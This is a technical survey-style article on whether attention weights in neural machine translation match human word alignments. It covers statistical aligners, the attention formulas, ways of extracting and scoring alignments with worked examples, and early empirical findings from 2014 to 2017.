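# Whether attention weights in neural translation models correspond to word alignments

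## What word alignment and attention are

Word alignment is the task of marking which words of a sentence, called the source, correspond to which words of its translation, called the target. It developed alongside the statistical translation systems of the 1990s, which learned to translate from large collections of sentence pairs. Attention is a component of the neural translation models that replaced those systems in the 2010s. Each time such a model produces a target word, it gives every position in the source a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. From 2014, researchers drew these weights as heatmaps, which are grids of light and dark cells. Many read the heatmaps as word alignments, taking a strongly marked cell to show which source word the model was translating at that moment.

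### Links between words

The English source sentence "And the European program has been implemented" has the French translation "Le programme européen a été mis en application". The pair extends by one adjective an example from Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, the article that gave the field its standard models. A bilingual reader would probably link the words like this:

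| Source word | Target word or words |
|---|---|
| And | (none) |
| the | Le |
| European | européen |
| program | programme |
| has | a |
| been | été |
| implemented | mis, en, application |

The adjective and the noun appear in opposite orders in the two languages. "Implemented" corresponds to three French words, while "And" corresponds to none. Target words can also lack a counterpart. When "I applaud the decision" becomes "J'applaudis à la décision", no English word corresponds to "à". Alignment models link such words to NULL, an invisible extra source word at position zero.

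*A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models* (Och and Ney, 2003) defines an alignment as any subset of the possible pairs of a source position and a target position. The example has 7 × 8 = 56 such pairs, and therefore 2⁵⁶ possible alignments, about 72 quadrillion. Och and Ney also warn that "correspondence" between words is subjective, and that idioms, free translations and missing function words are particularly hard for people to align. A gold alignment, which human annotators make as a reference, is thus a considered judgement that leaves some room for dispute.

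### How a statistical aligner infers links

Gold alignments are scarce. Annotating them by hand is expensive, as Collins points out in *Statistical Machine Translation*, and has to be repeated for every new collection of texts. Statistical aligners instead treat the alignment as a hidden variable, which is never observed but would explain the data, and infer it from sentence pairs alone.

IBM Model 1, the simplest of the five models that Brown and colleagues proposed, describes an imaginary procedure for producing a target sentence y₁ … yₘ from a source sentence x₁ … xₙ. The procedure picks the length m. For each target position i it picks a source position aᵢ, with all n + 1 options (NULL included) equally likely. It then draws the target word from a probabilistic dictionary, in which t(y | x) is the probability that source word x produces target word y. The probability of a target sentence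 together with one particular alignment a is

$$p(y,a\mid x)=\frac{\epsilon}{(n+1)^m}\prod_{i=1}^{m}t(y_i\mid x_{a_i}),$$

where ε is a constant that takes care of the length.

An aligner has to run this backwards. It has both sentences and needs the probability of each link. By the definition of conditional probability, p(a | x, y) = p(y, a | x) / p(y | x), and the denominator is the sum of p(y, a | x) over all (n + 1)ᵐ alignments. That sum looks unmanageable, but each factor in the product involves only one aᵢ, so the sum of products equals a product of sums:

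$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\epsilon}{(n+1)^m}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=0}^{n}t(y_i\mid x_k).$$

On division the constants cancel and one factor per target word remains. The probability that target word i comes from source word j, given both sentences, is

$$p(a_i=j\mid x,y)=\frac{t(y_i\mid x_j)}{\sum_{k=0}^{n}t(y_i\mid x_k)}.$$

Statisticians call this a posterior probability, because it takes the observed target word into account. Birch and Koehn (2010), in *MT Marathon Statistical machine translation*, give an example with the source "la maison" and the target "the house", ignoring NULL. The translation probabilities are t(the | la) = 0.7, t(the | maison) = 0.1, t(house | la) = 0.05 and t(house | maison) = 0.8. The posterior probability that "the" comes from "la" is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. Listing all the alignments gives the same answer. The products of the translation probabilities for the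 four possible alignments are 0.56, 0.035, 0.08 and 0.005, which add up to 0.68. The two alignments that link "the" to "la" contribute 0.595, and 0.595 / 0.68 = 0.875.

The aligner starts with neither a dictionary nor alignments. It could build a dictionary from alignments by counting how often each word translates each other word, and it could compute alignments from a dictionary. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two steps. The tutorial *Model 1 EM example* runs it on three pairs: "the house / das Haus", "the book / das Buch" and "a book / ein Buch". All dictionary entries start equal, so every link in a sentence is equally probable and counts as half an occurrence. Because "book" and "Buch" appear together twice, t(Buch | book) rises to 0.5 after one round, while t(Buch | the) stays at 0.25. The link between "book" and "Buch" in the second pair now has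 posterior probability 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Counting again with the updated link probabilities raises t(Buch | book) to about 0.64. Brown and colleagues proved that the likelihood for Model 1 has a single peak, so different starting values lead to the same result as long as none of them is zero.

Model 1 ignores word order. If "the" occurs twice in the source, the model splits its links evenly between the two occurrences, wherever they stand. The hidden Markov model (HMM) in Vogel, Ney and Tillmann's *HMM-Based Word Alignment in Statistical Translation* (1996) makes each link depend on the position of the previous one, so neighbouring words tend to link to neighbouring words. IBM Model 4 adds a "fertility" for each source word, a probability distribution over how many target words it produces, and places those words relative to the ones it has already placed. Most researchers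 came to use these models through Och's free program *GIZA++* (2001), which trains them in succession, starting each from the values that the simpler one found. Li, in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), judges that GIZA++ remained the state of the art well into the 2010s. Its main rival is fast_align, introduced in Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith's *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2* (2013). It gives Model 1 an adjustable preference for links near the diagonal (early words with early words, late with late) and trains about ten times faster than Model 4.

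All these models link each target word to at most one source word, so they can't link a German compound such as "Zahnarzttermin" to both words of "dentist's appointment" in the source. Symmetrisation addresses this by running the aligner in both directions and merging the results. Taking the intersection of the two alignments keeps only the most reliable links, while taking the union keeps them all. A common compromise starts from the intersection and adds adjacent links from the union.

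The refinements reduce alignment errors considerably. On English–French, Ngo Ho and Yvon (2019), in *Neural Baselines for Word Alignment*, measured an alignment error rate of 40.1% for Model 1, 15.2% for fast_align, 12.0% for the HMM and 10.0% for Model 4, where lower is better. Whether attention can be said to align words well or badly therefore depends heavily on which aligner it is compared with.

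Better alignments do not guarantee better translations, even among statistical systems. The usual yardstick for translation is BLEU, which measures how much of a system's output also occurs in a human reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1p_2p_3p_4\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here pₖ is the share of k-word sequences in the output that match the reference, with each sequence matched at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The first factor penalises output whose length c is less than the reference length r. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, and higher scores are better. For French–English, Dyer and colleagues found a lower error rate with Model 4 than with fast_align (10.4 against 16.6), but the translation system they built on fast_align's links scored slightly higher in BLEU (27.7 against 27.4).

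### One step of attention

The first neural translation models had no equivalent of an alignment link. An encoder network compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder network generated the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015) suspected that this single vector was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences, so in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* they kept one vector per source position.

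Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update an internal state at each word. One runs from left to right and the other from right to left. The encoder state hⱼ joins the two internal states at position j, so it contains information about the whole sentence, with most emphasis on the words around j. The decoder is also a recurrent network, and its state sᵢ₋₁ reflects the translation so far. The decoder produces target word i in four operations.

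It begins by scoring every source position, comparing its own state with each encoder state. W, U and v are numbers that training sets:

$$e_{ij}=v^{\top}\tanh(W s_{i-1}+U h_j).$$

A function known as softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These are the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(e_{ik})}.$$

The weights then serve as proportions in a mixture of the encoder states, the context vector:

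$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}h_j.$$

Last, the decoder updates its state and computes a probability for every word in the target vocabulary, where f and g are trained networks:

$$s_i=f(s_{i-1},y_{i-1},c_i),\qquad p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x)=g(y_{i-1},s_i,c_i).$$

Suppose the source is "la maison bleue", the decoder has already written "the", and the scores for the three positions are 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The context vector is 84 per cent h₃, and a well-trained decoder would give "blue" a high probability. Stacking these rows of weights, one per target word, gives the attention matrix that a heatmap displays.

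Training adjusts all of these networks together to make the reference translations more probable. It uses no alignments, and the objective does not reward placing weight on the word that an annotator would link. Researchers adopted attention because it improved translation. On an English–French test set, the model of Bahdanau and colleagues scored 26.75 BLEU, against 17.82 for a comparable model with a single source vector, and its quality did not decline on sentences of 50 words or more.

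Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler scores, including the plain dot product of a decoder state and an encoder state. Their decoder also updates its state before computing the weights, rather than after. It still predicts the target word after computing the weights.

The Transformer, introduced by Vaswani and colleagues in 2017, replaces recurrence with attention throughout. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes attention in general as comparing a query vector with a set of key vectors and using the resulting weights to mix a set of value vectors. The Transformer scores each query and key by their dot product divided by the square root of their number of dimensions. In the encoder, queries, keys and values all come from the source sentence, and the decoder also applies attention to the words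 it has produced so far. Cross-attention, which corresponds to the recurrent model's attention, takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder states. Each decoder layer has several cross-attention heads, which compute separate weights in parallel from their own trained projections of the vectors, and the layer then combines their results. The standard 2017 version had six decoder layers with eight heads each, so it produces 48 cross-attention matrices for every sentence pair, and reading an alignment from it requires choosing among them or averaging them.

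### How a weight differs from a link

The formulas for the posterior and the attention weight both divide a positive number for position j by the sum of such numbers over all positions. If the score eᵢⱼ were the logarithm of t(yᵢ | xⱼ), and NULL had its own position, softmax would return exactly the Model 1 posterior. Bahdanau and colleagues suggested reading αᵢⱼ as the probability that target word i "is aligned to, or translated from," source word j. This is an interpretation of the computation, and nothing in the training procedure makes it true. They also stated in the same paper that their model, unlike traditional systems, does not treat alignment as a latent (that is, hidden) variable, which describes the computation itself.

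The posterior probability of an alignment link depends on the target word. For the source "la maison", the probability of a link to "la" is 0.875 when the target word is "the" and about 0.06 (0.05 / 0.85) when it is "house". An attention weight instead depends on the source and the target words already written, so it is the same whichever word comes next.

Attention weights also differ from Model 1's posteriors in what they represent. Model 1 assumes that each target word comes from only one source word, so a posterior of 0.5 on each of two source words expresses uncertainty about which one is the origin. Attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that the decoder mixes two vectors in equal parts, with no uncertainty involved. Model 1 also computes a probability for the target word from each source word separately and then averages these probabilities, so a source word's posterior is its share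 of the total. The attention model averages the vectors first and makes a single prediction from the mixture, its own state and the previous word, so no part of the resulting probability belongs to position j alone. After "mis en", for example, the French context already makes "application" a likely continuation, and the decoder may predict it correctly with many different attention weights.

Model 1 links words, whereas an attention weight applies to an encoder state, and the state at "bleue" also contains information about "maison". A high weight on a position therefore shows that the decoder used the vector there, but not which source words supplied the useful information in it.

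Good translation sometimes requires attention weights to differ from word alignments. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, a system must choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the choice depends on the noun that follows. A strict word-by-word alignment links "l'" to "the" and "homme" to "man". Bahdanau and colleagues found that their model gave weight to both English words when producing "l'", and they counted this as an advantage of attention over fixed links.

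### Agreement, plausibility and faithfulness

Discussions of attention heatmaps often conflate three claims that need different evidence. To measure agreement with human alignments, annotators link the words of several hundred sentence pairs, and a score records how often the strongest attention weights match their links. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Bahdanau and colleagues called their model's alignments "linguistically plausible" based on four sample sentences, which are reasonable evidence of plausibility but weak evidence of anything more. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's output. People cannot determine this by looking at the weights; they need to experiment on the model, for example by altering the weights or removing source words and observing whether the translation changes.

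A model's attention weights can match a gold alignment without showing what its output depends on, or the reverse. The weights might match the gold alignment in every row even though the decoder would have produced the same words without them. Conversely, any weight on "man" while the model produces "l'" counts as an error against a strict gold alignment. But if shifting that weight elsewhere made the model write "le" instead, the weight would be a faithful sign of what the choice depended on.

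## How an alignment is read off attention weights and scored

A gold alignment is a set of links, whereas an attention matrix is a grid of fractions. To measure how well the two agree, researchers either convert the weights into links or score the weights directly, and both routes involve choices that affect the result. An invented example illustrates them. The German source sentence is "ich habe das Buch gelesen" (word for word, "I have the book read"), and the English target sentence is "I read the book". Suppose that a translation model gives these attention weights:

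| | ich | habe | das | Buch | gelesen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| read | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| book | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The gold alignment has four "sure" links, which are unambiguous: I–ich, read–gelesen, the–das and book–Buch. It also has one "possible" link, read–habe, because the auxiliary verb "habe" helps express the past tense but has no English word of its own. The largest weights for "I" and "book" fall on the right source words. For "read", the largest weight falls on the auxiliary instead of the main verb, and for "the", it falls on the noun instead of the article.

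### Forced and free decoding

A gold alignment applies only to one pair of sentences. A model translating freely might render the German sentence as "I have read the book", and the annotators' links would not cover the word "have". Most comparisons therefore use forced decoding. At each step, the researcher feeds the decoder the reference translation up to that point, regardless of what the model would have produced, and records the attention weights. These weights form a matrix with one row for each target word that the annotators saw. According to Li, Luong and colleagues already used this method in 2015.

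Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that forced decoding may make the model produce words to which it assigns low probability, and that the weights for those words may be noisy. In free decoding, the model generates its own translation instead. Ideally, annotators would then align that translation with the source by hand, but Ding and colleagues judged this too costly. They ran an automatic aligner in both directions and treated the links found both times as sure and the rest as possible. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, also used free decoding and took the links from fast_align. Free decoding tests a model under normal conditions, but automatic links are a less reliable standard than manual ones.

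### One row per word

Many translation models work with pieces of words. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) gives an example in which "cherry-pick" becomes six pieces: "ch", "er", "ry", "-", "p" and "ick". Annotators link whole words, so the pieces have to be merged before scoring.

When words are split into pieces, Koehn and Knowles add the weights of a source word's pieces and average the rows of a target word's pieces. If the model splits "Buch" into "Bu" and "ch", and each piece has a weight of 0.25 in the row for "the", the weight for "Buch" in that row is 0.50. If the model writes "book" in two pieces, with weights of 0.85 and 0.65 on "Buch", the weight of "book" on "Buch" is the average, 0.75. Both steps keep the total of each row at 1.

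Zenkel and colleagues choose links before merging. For each target piece they take the source piece with the highest weight, and they link two words if any of their pieces are linked. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rule for linking words. Choosing links first can produce a different alignment from merging first, even with the same weights. With "Buch" split evenly, the strongest single piece for "the" is "das", at 0.40, so "the" is linked correctly even though "Buch" has more total weight. This method puts source words with many pieces at a disadvantage, and it allows a target word with many pieces to have several links.

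Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, avoided merging by training their models on whole words. They did this because they wanted to sort their results by part of speech, which applies to whole words. They limited the vocabulary to the 30,000 most common words in each language.

For a Transformer, a common baseline averages the attention matrices of all heads and layers. Ding and colleagues averaged only the heads of the final layer.

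### From weights to links

The usual rule links each target word to the source word with the highest weight. In the example this gives I–ich, read–habe, the–Buch and book–Buch. The number of links always equals the number of target words.

A threshold is more flexible because it keeps every link whose weight exceeds a fixed value. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 keeps all five gold links and one wrong link, the–Buch. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only I–ich and book–Buch. The researcher has to choose the value, and a good choice for one model or language pair may be a poor one for another. Thresholds remain common in recent word aligners, including *TransAlign* (2025) and *OmniAlign* (2026), although these programs apply them to similarity scores between source and target word vectors, not to attention weights.

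Researchers also combine the alignments from two translation directions, as they did with statistical aligners. A model that translates English into German has a matrix with one row per German word. Suppose its highest weights link "ich" to "I", "habe" and "gelesen" to "read", "das" to "the", and "Buch" to "book". The intersection of these five links with the four from the German–English model is I–ich, read–habe and book–Buch. The union contains six links, the same six that the threshold of 0.25 produced. Zenkel and colleagues and Garg and colleagues use grow-diagonal, a version of the usual compromise between intersection and union.

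Combining both translation directions makes sense for producing a good alignment but is less suitable for finding out what attention does during a translation, because half the evidence comes from translating in the opposite direction.

### Alignment error rate

The standard score for the extracted links is the alignment error rate, or AER. Och and Ney proposed it in *A Comparison of Alignment Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, together with the distinction between sure and possible links. Two annotators align each sentence pair, marking unambiguous links as sure and doubtful ones, such as those within idioms, as possible. The gold alignment keeps the sure links that both annotators marked and the possible links that either marked.

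Let S be the set of sure links, P the set of possible links and A the set of predicted links. Every sure link also counts as possible, so P contains S. Precision is the share of predicted links that are at least possible, and recall is the share of sure links that the prediction includes:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap P|}{|A|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap S|}{|S|}.$$

AER combines the same counts:

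$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}.$$

A predicted link is an error only if neither annotator considered it possible, and a missing link is an error only if both considered it sure. Either annotator's sure links would therefore score a perfect 0.

The highest-weight rule predicts four links in the example. Two of them are sure (I–ich and book–Buch), and three are at least possible (the same two and read–habe). The AER is 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.375. The other extraction rules give different scores for the same German–English weights:

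| Extraction rule | Links | Sure links found | Possible links found | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weight per target word | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Any-piece rule, "Buch" split evenly | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Weight above 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.333 |
| Weight above 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.100 |
| Intersection with the reverse direction | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.286 |
| Union with the reverse direction | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.100 |

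A single short sentence exaggerates the differences, but they also appear on real test sets. When Zenkel and colleagues averaged the attention of a Transformer, the AER on German–English was 66.5% in one direction and 57.0% in the other, and merging the two reduced it to 50.9%.

Gold alignments also differ in the share of links marked sure. Ghader and Monz count 10,534 links in a widely used German–English set of 508 sentence pairs, of which 91% are sure. *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation* (Fraser and Marcu, 2007) reports 4,376 sure links and 19,222 possible ones in a French–English set of 484 pairs. With so many possible links, a predicted link is much less likely to count as wrong. This probably helps explain why Li lists error rates for GIZA++ of 5.5% on French–English and 18.7% on German–English, though the languages and training data also differ. An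 AER for attention is therefore hard to interpret without the AER of a statistical aligner on the same sentences.

### Scoring the weights themselves

Under the highest-weight rule, AER takes into account only which source word has the highest weight for each target word. For "the", the model puts 0.50 on "Buch" and 0.40 on the correct word, "das", but the score would be the same if the weights were 0.97 and 0.01. Several other measures use more of the matrix.

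Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted AER to fractional links. Their version, SAER, adds up weights where AER counts links:

$$\text{SAER}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,(s_{ij}+p_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}(\alpha_{ij}+s_{ij})}.$$

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if a sure link joins target word i to source word j, and 0 otherwise. pᵢⱼ is defined the same way for possible links, which include the sure ones. In the example, the weights on sure links add up to 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.75 = 2.25. Including the possible link read–habe raises the total to 2.70. The attention weights add up to 4, because each of the four rows sums to 1, and there are 4 sure links, so SAER is 1 − (2.25 + 2.70) / (4 + 4) = 0.381.

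Koehn and Knowles used two scores that treat sure and possible links alike, so all five gold links count equally here. Their match score is the share of target words for which the linked source word has the highest weight. When a target word has n links, it counts as correct if those n source words have the n highest weights. "Read" therefore counts as correct, because its two linked words, "habe" and "gelesen", have the two highest weights. Only "the" fails, so the match score is 3 out of 4. The probability mass score adds up the weights on each target word's linked source words and averages these totals over the target words.

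Ghader and Monz measured the distance between attention and alignment with a cross-entropy, which they call attention loss. They first turn the links into weights. If target word i has n linked source words, each of these gets a gold weight gᵢⱼ of 1/n, and all other source words get 0. The loss for the target word is

$$L_i=-\sum_j g_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}.$$

The loss for "I" is −ln 0.80 = 0.223. For "read" it is the average of −ln 0.45 and −ln 0.30, or 1.001. Because of the logarithm, a near-zero weight on a linked word produces a large loss. If the weight on "das" fell from 0.40 to 0.01, the loss for "the" would rise from 0.916 to 4.605, and that word would dominate the average for the sentence.

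The last measure, entropy, needs no alignment. It describes how widely the weights in a row are spread:

$$H_i=-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}.$$

Entropy is 0 when one source word has all the weight. It is highest when all the weights are equal, and then it equals the natural logarithm of the number of source words, which is 1.609 for five words.

| Target word | Linked source words | Match | Probability mass | Attention loss | Entropy |
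|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ich | yes | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.748 |
| read | habe, gelesen | yes | 0.75 | 1.001 | 1.331 |
| the | das | no | 0.40 | 0.916 | 1.046 |
| book | Buch | yes | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.860 |
| Mean | | 3 of 4 | 0.675 | 0.607 | 0.996 |

Which word the model aligns worst depends on the measure. "The" has the lowest probability mass and is the only word that fails the match test, but "read" has the highest loss. This is partly because the loss can't reach 0 for a word with two links. Even a perfect division of 0.5 and 0.5 would give "read" a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Comparisons between kinds of words need to allow for this minimum loss, because some kinds have more links than others. In the German–English gold alignment, Ghader and Monz found an average of 1.1 source words for each noun and 1.2 for each verb.

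Entropy measures how concentrated the attention weights are, regardless of whether they fall on the correct source words. Swapping the weights on "Buch" (0.75) and "ich" (0.02) in the row for "book" would make the alignment badly wrong but leave the entropy at 0.860. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) therefore pairs entropy with an agreement score based on the attention weights of the links that fast_align finds.

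Li raises a difficulty for all measures that compare weights with links. People can say whether two words correspond, but they cannot reliably assign fractions to the correspondence, so no human gold standard for the weights exists. The equal shares in the attention loss are a convention. Tu and colleagues caution against treating a weight as the proportion of a source word that the model has translated, since encoder states also carry context. A mean probability mass of 0.675 does not imply that about two thirds of the translation came from the linked words.

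### Words with several links or none

The highest-weight rule gives every target word exactly one link, which rules out a perfect score on many sentences. Suppose the annotators had marked read–habe as sure, making five sure links. Four predicted links could then cover only four of them, and the best possible AER would be 1 − (4 + 4) / (4 + 5) = 0.111. SAER has the same minimum in this case, because a row's weights add up to 1 even when the row has two sure links. Intersecting two directions is stricter, because it allows each source and target word at most one link. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) notes that requiring both directions to agree misses many links between distant languages such as English and Chinese, where groups of words often correspond to other groups.

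Target words without a counterpart cause the opposite problem. If the translation were "So I read the book", "so" would have no gold link, but the rule would still give it one. With the other weights unchanged, the AER would rise from 0.375 to 1 − (2 + 3) / (5 + 4) = 0.444. This error is unavoidable because the attention weights must add up to 1 over the source words.

The other measures treat unlinked words differently. Koehn and Knowles leave them out of their match score. Ghader and Monz treat them as linked to every source word, so their attention loss is lowest when the weights are spread evenly, and even then it is 1.609 for a source of five words. If a model puts all its weight on a comma when it produces the unlinked word "so", AER counts an error, the match score is unaffected, and the attention loss is very large.

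### When a statistical aligner is the standard

Using fast_align instead of annotators lets researchers score any amount of text, including a model's own translations, but fast_align makes many errors. On the German–English set of 508 pairs, Zenkel and colleagues measured an AER of 27.0% for its merged links. *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports between 37.4% and 39.6% on the same benchmark, depending on how the two directions are combined. Even the intersection, which keeps only links found in both directions, had a precision of 82.2% and a recall of 47.6%.

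These errors can distort a match score in either direction. If fast_align correctly linked "the" to "das", the example would score 3 out of 4. If it linked "the" to "Buch", as the attention weights do, the score would be 4 out of 4. Such shared mistakes are plausible because some words are hard for both methods to align. Koehn and Knowles show a sentence in which neither attention nor fast_align clearly aligns "have been" with the German "sind". A large gap between attention and fast_align is still informative, but a difference of a few points may come from the aligner's errors.

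Baseline results for statistical aligners also vary. For GIZA++ on the German–English set, Li lists an AER of 18.7%, Zenkel and colleagues report 21.4%, and Ghader and Monz report 31%. An attention model with an AER of 25% would beat GIZA++ in one comparison and lose in the other two. The training data and the method of merging directions differ among such experiments, and Garg and colleagues found that splitting words into pieces also helps statistical aligners.

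### AER and translation quality

Fraser and Marcu argued that researchers should stop using AER. They tested statistical systems, which build their phrase dictionaries from word alignments. To produce better and worse alignments, they gave GIZA++ from a sixteenth of their French–English training data to eight times as much, and merged the two alignment directions in three ways. They then built a translation system from each alignment and measured its BLEU score. Differences in AER accounted for only 16% of the variation in BLEU (r² = 0.16).

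They traced the problem partly to the formula. Suppose that there are 100 sure links and that two aligners each predict 100 links. For the first aligner, 50 predictions are sure and none of the others is even possible, so precision and recall are both 0.50. For the second, 25 predictions are sure and another 50 are possible, which gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.25. AER is 0.50 in both cases, although the second aligner misses three quarters of the sure links. The F-measure, a standard way of combining precision and recall, does distinguish them:

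$$F=\frac{1}{\dfrac{\alpha}{\text{precision}}+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\text{recall}}}.$$

The constant α (unrelated to the attention weights) sets how much precision counts relative to recall. At α = 0.5, the first aligner scores 0.50 and the second 0.375. Because AER lacks this penalty for imbalance, an aligner can score well by predicting only a few safe links. Fraser found that systems tuned to minimise AER predicted very few links and reached error rates of around 5% on French–English, but their alignments were very poor for translation.

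Changing the measure improved the correlation. On the original annotation, the balanced F-measure reached an r² of only 0.20, but setting α = 0.1, which gives recall much more weight, raised it to 0.80. Fraser and Marcu also re-annotated 110 sentences with sure links only, where the best setting, α = 0.4, gave 0.85. On the full French–English data, r² was lower, at most 0.64. They chose the best α using the same systems for which they reported the correlation, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

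The criticism applies only partly to attention. The highest-weight rule fixes the number of links, so a model cannot improve its AER by predicting fewer of them. Thresholds and intersections do allow this, and for those methods precision and recall are more informative than AER alone. The weak correlation with BLEU comes from systems that use the scored alignments to translate. An attention model never uses the extracted links, so it is a separate question whether closer agreement with a gold alignment is associated with better translation. To address it, Ghader and Monz calculated the rank correlation, across target words, between the attention loss and the model's prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the reference word a low probability.

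## What the first comparisons found, 2014 to 2017

For about a year after attention appeared, the only evidence that it worked as alignment was a few heatmaps and better translations. Between 2015 and 2017, several groups compared the weights with gold alignments or with links produced by statistical aligners. Their results ranged from nearly matching a statistical aligner to almost complete disagreement.

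### Four heatmaps

Bahdanau and colleagues printed four heatmaps. Each has an English sentence along the top and the model's French translation down the side, with weights shaded from black (0) to white (1). They describe one sentence as arbitrary and drew the other three at random from test-set sentences of 10 to 20 words that contained no words outside the model's 30,000-word vocabulary. The random draw prevented them from picking the best-looking examples, but the restriction favoured easy sentences. The model scored 34.16 BLEU on sentences with no out-of-vocabulary words, compared with 26.75 on the whole test set.

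In all four heatmaps, most of the strong weights lie along the diagonal. This is weak evidence of alignment, because English and French have similar word orders, and matching words by position alone would also produce a diagonal. The weights off the diagonal are more informative. The model translated "The agreement on the European Economic Area was signed in August 1992" as "L'accord sur la zone économique européenne a été signé en août 1992". When it produced "zone", the weight skipped two adjectives to land on "Area". The weight then moved back one word to "Economic" for "économique" and another to "European" for "européenne", a reversal that matching by position could not have produced.

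In the "l'homme" example, the model gave weight to both "the" and "man" when producing "l'". This example comes from another of the four heatmaps, for a sentence that ends with "the man said". Bahdanau and colleagues report similar behaviour in all four, which also contain "l'accord", "l'environnement" and "l'équipement".

They reasonably see this as an advantage over fixed links, but it makes the heatmaps hard to count as evidence against the model. On this view, weights that follow the expected links, as with "zone", show correct alignment, and weights that depart from them, as with "l'", show something better than alignment. Distinguishing a useful departure from a mistake would require an experiment on the model, and the article reports none.

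Li later found that, in the same heatmap, the model also puts weight on "said" when producing several French tokens around "dit". For one punctuation mark, the weight is nearly as large as for "dit" itself. Li calls this a spurious alignment. Bahdanau and colleagues, however, had concluded from the four sentences that the model "can correctly align each target word with the relevant words". In 2015, Luong and colleagues drew heatmaps for English–German and found the patterns less sharp than the French ones. They suggested that the difficulty of translating into German might be the reason.

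### Unknown words as an indirect test

The next evidence came from work on translating rare words. Neural models of the time could write only the words in a fixed vocabulary, usually the 30,000 to 80,000 most common ones, and put a placeholder in place of any other word. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis", which their model rendered as "Le", "de" and "à", each followed by a placeholder. A program that could match each placeholder to its source word could look up "ecotax" in a dictionary and copy "Pont-de-Buis" unchanged.

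Their model had no attention. They used the Berkeley aligner, a statistical program that trains two aligners, one in each translation direction, to produce matching alignments, to mark in the training text where each unknown French word came from. The model learned to output a relative source position along with each placeholder for an unknown word. Replacing the placeholders raised its BLEU score by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

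With attention, the model needs no such annotation. In *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014) took the source word with the highest attention weight at each placeholder. They looked the word up in a dictionary built with fast_align if it began with a lower-case letter, and copied it otherwise. Luong and colleagues used the same technique a year later and gained 1.9 BLEU on English–German. They took this to show that their models "do learn useful alignments" for unknown words.

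| System | Direction | BLEU before | BLEU after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, no attention, 40,000 target words | English–French | 30.4 | 32.7 | 2.3 |
| Jean and colleagues, 30,000 words | English–French | 29.97 | 33.08 | 3.11 |
| Same, 500,000 words | English–French | 33.36 | 34.11 | 0.75 |
| Jean and colleagues, 50,000 words | English–German | 16.46 | 18.97 | 2.51 |
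| Same, 500,000 words | English–German | 17.46 | 18.89 | 1.43 |
| Luong and colleagues, best single model | English–German | 19.0 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Same, location-based attention | English–German | 18.1 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| Luong and colleagues, dot-product attention | German–English | 22.8 | 24.9 | 2.1 |

The gains show that the highest weight often falls on the right source word, but they don't measure how often. A placeholder never matches the reference translation, so replacing it with a wrong word barely lowers BLEU, while a right word adds a match. Even a pointer that was right only half the time would raise the score. The gain also depends on the number of placeholders. A larger vocabulary, which leaves fewer of them, cut the English–French gain from 3.11 to 0.75, so the drop is weak evidence about the quality of the attention.

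Luong and colleagues' comparison of two English–German models is more useful. Location-based attention, which computes its weights from the decoder's state alone, gained only 1.2 BLEU with the same vocabulary size, and they concluded that it does not learn good alignments. The gain therefore depends at least partly on where the weights fall.

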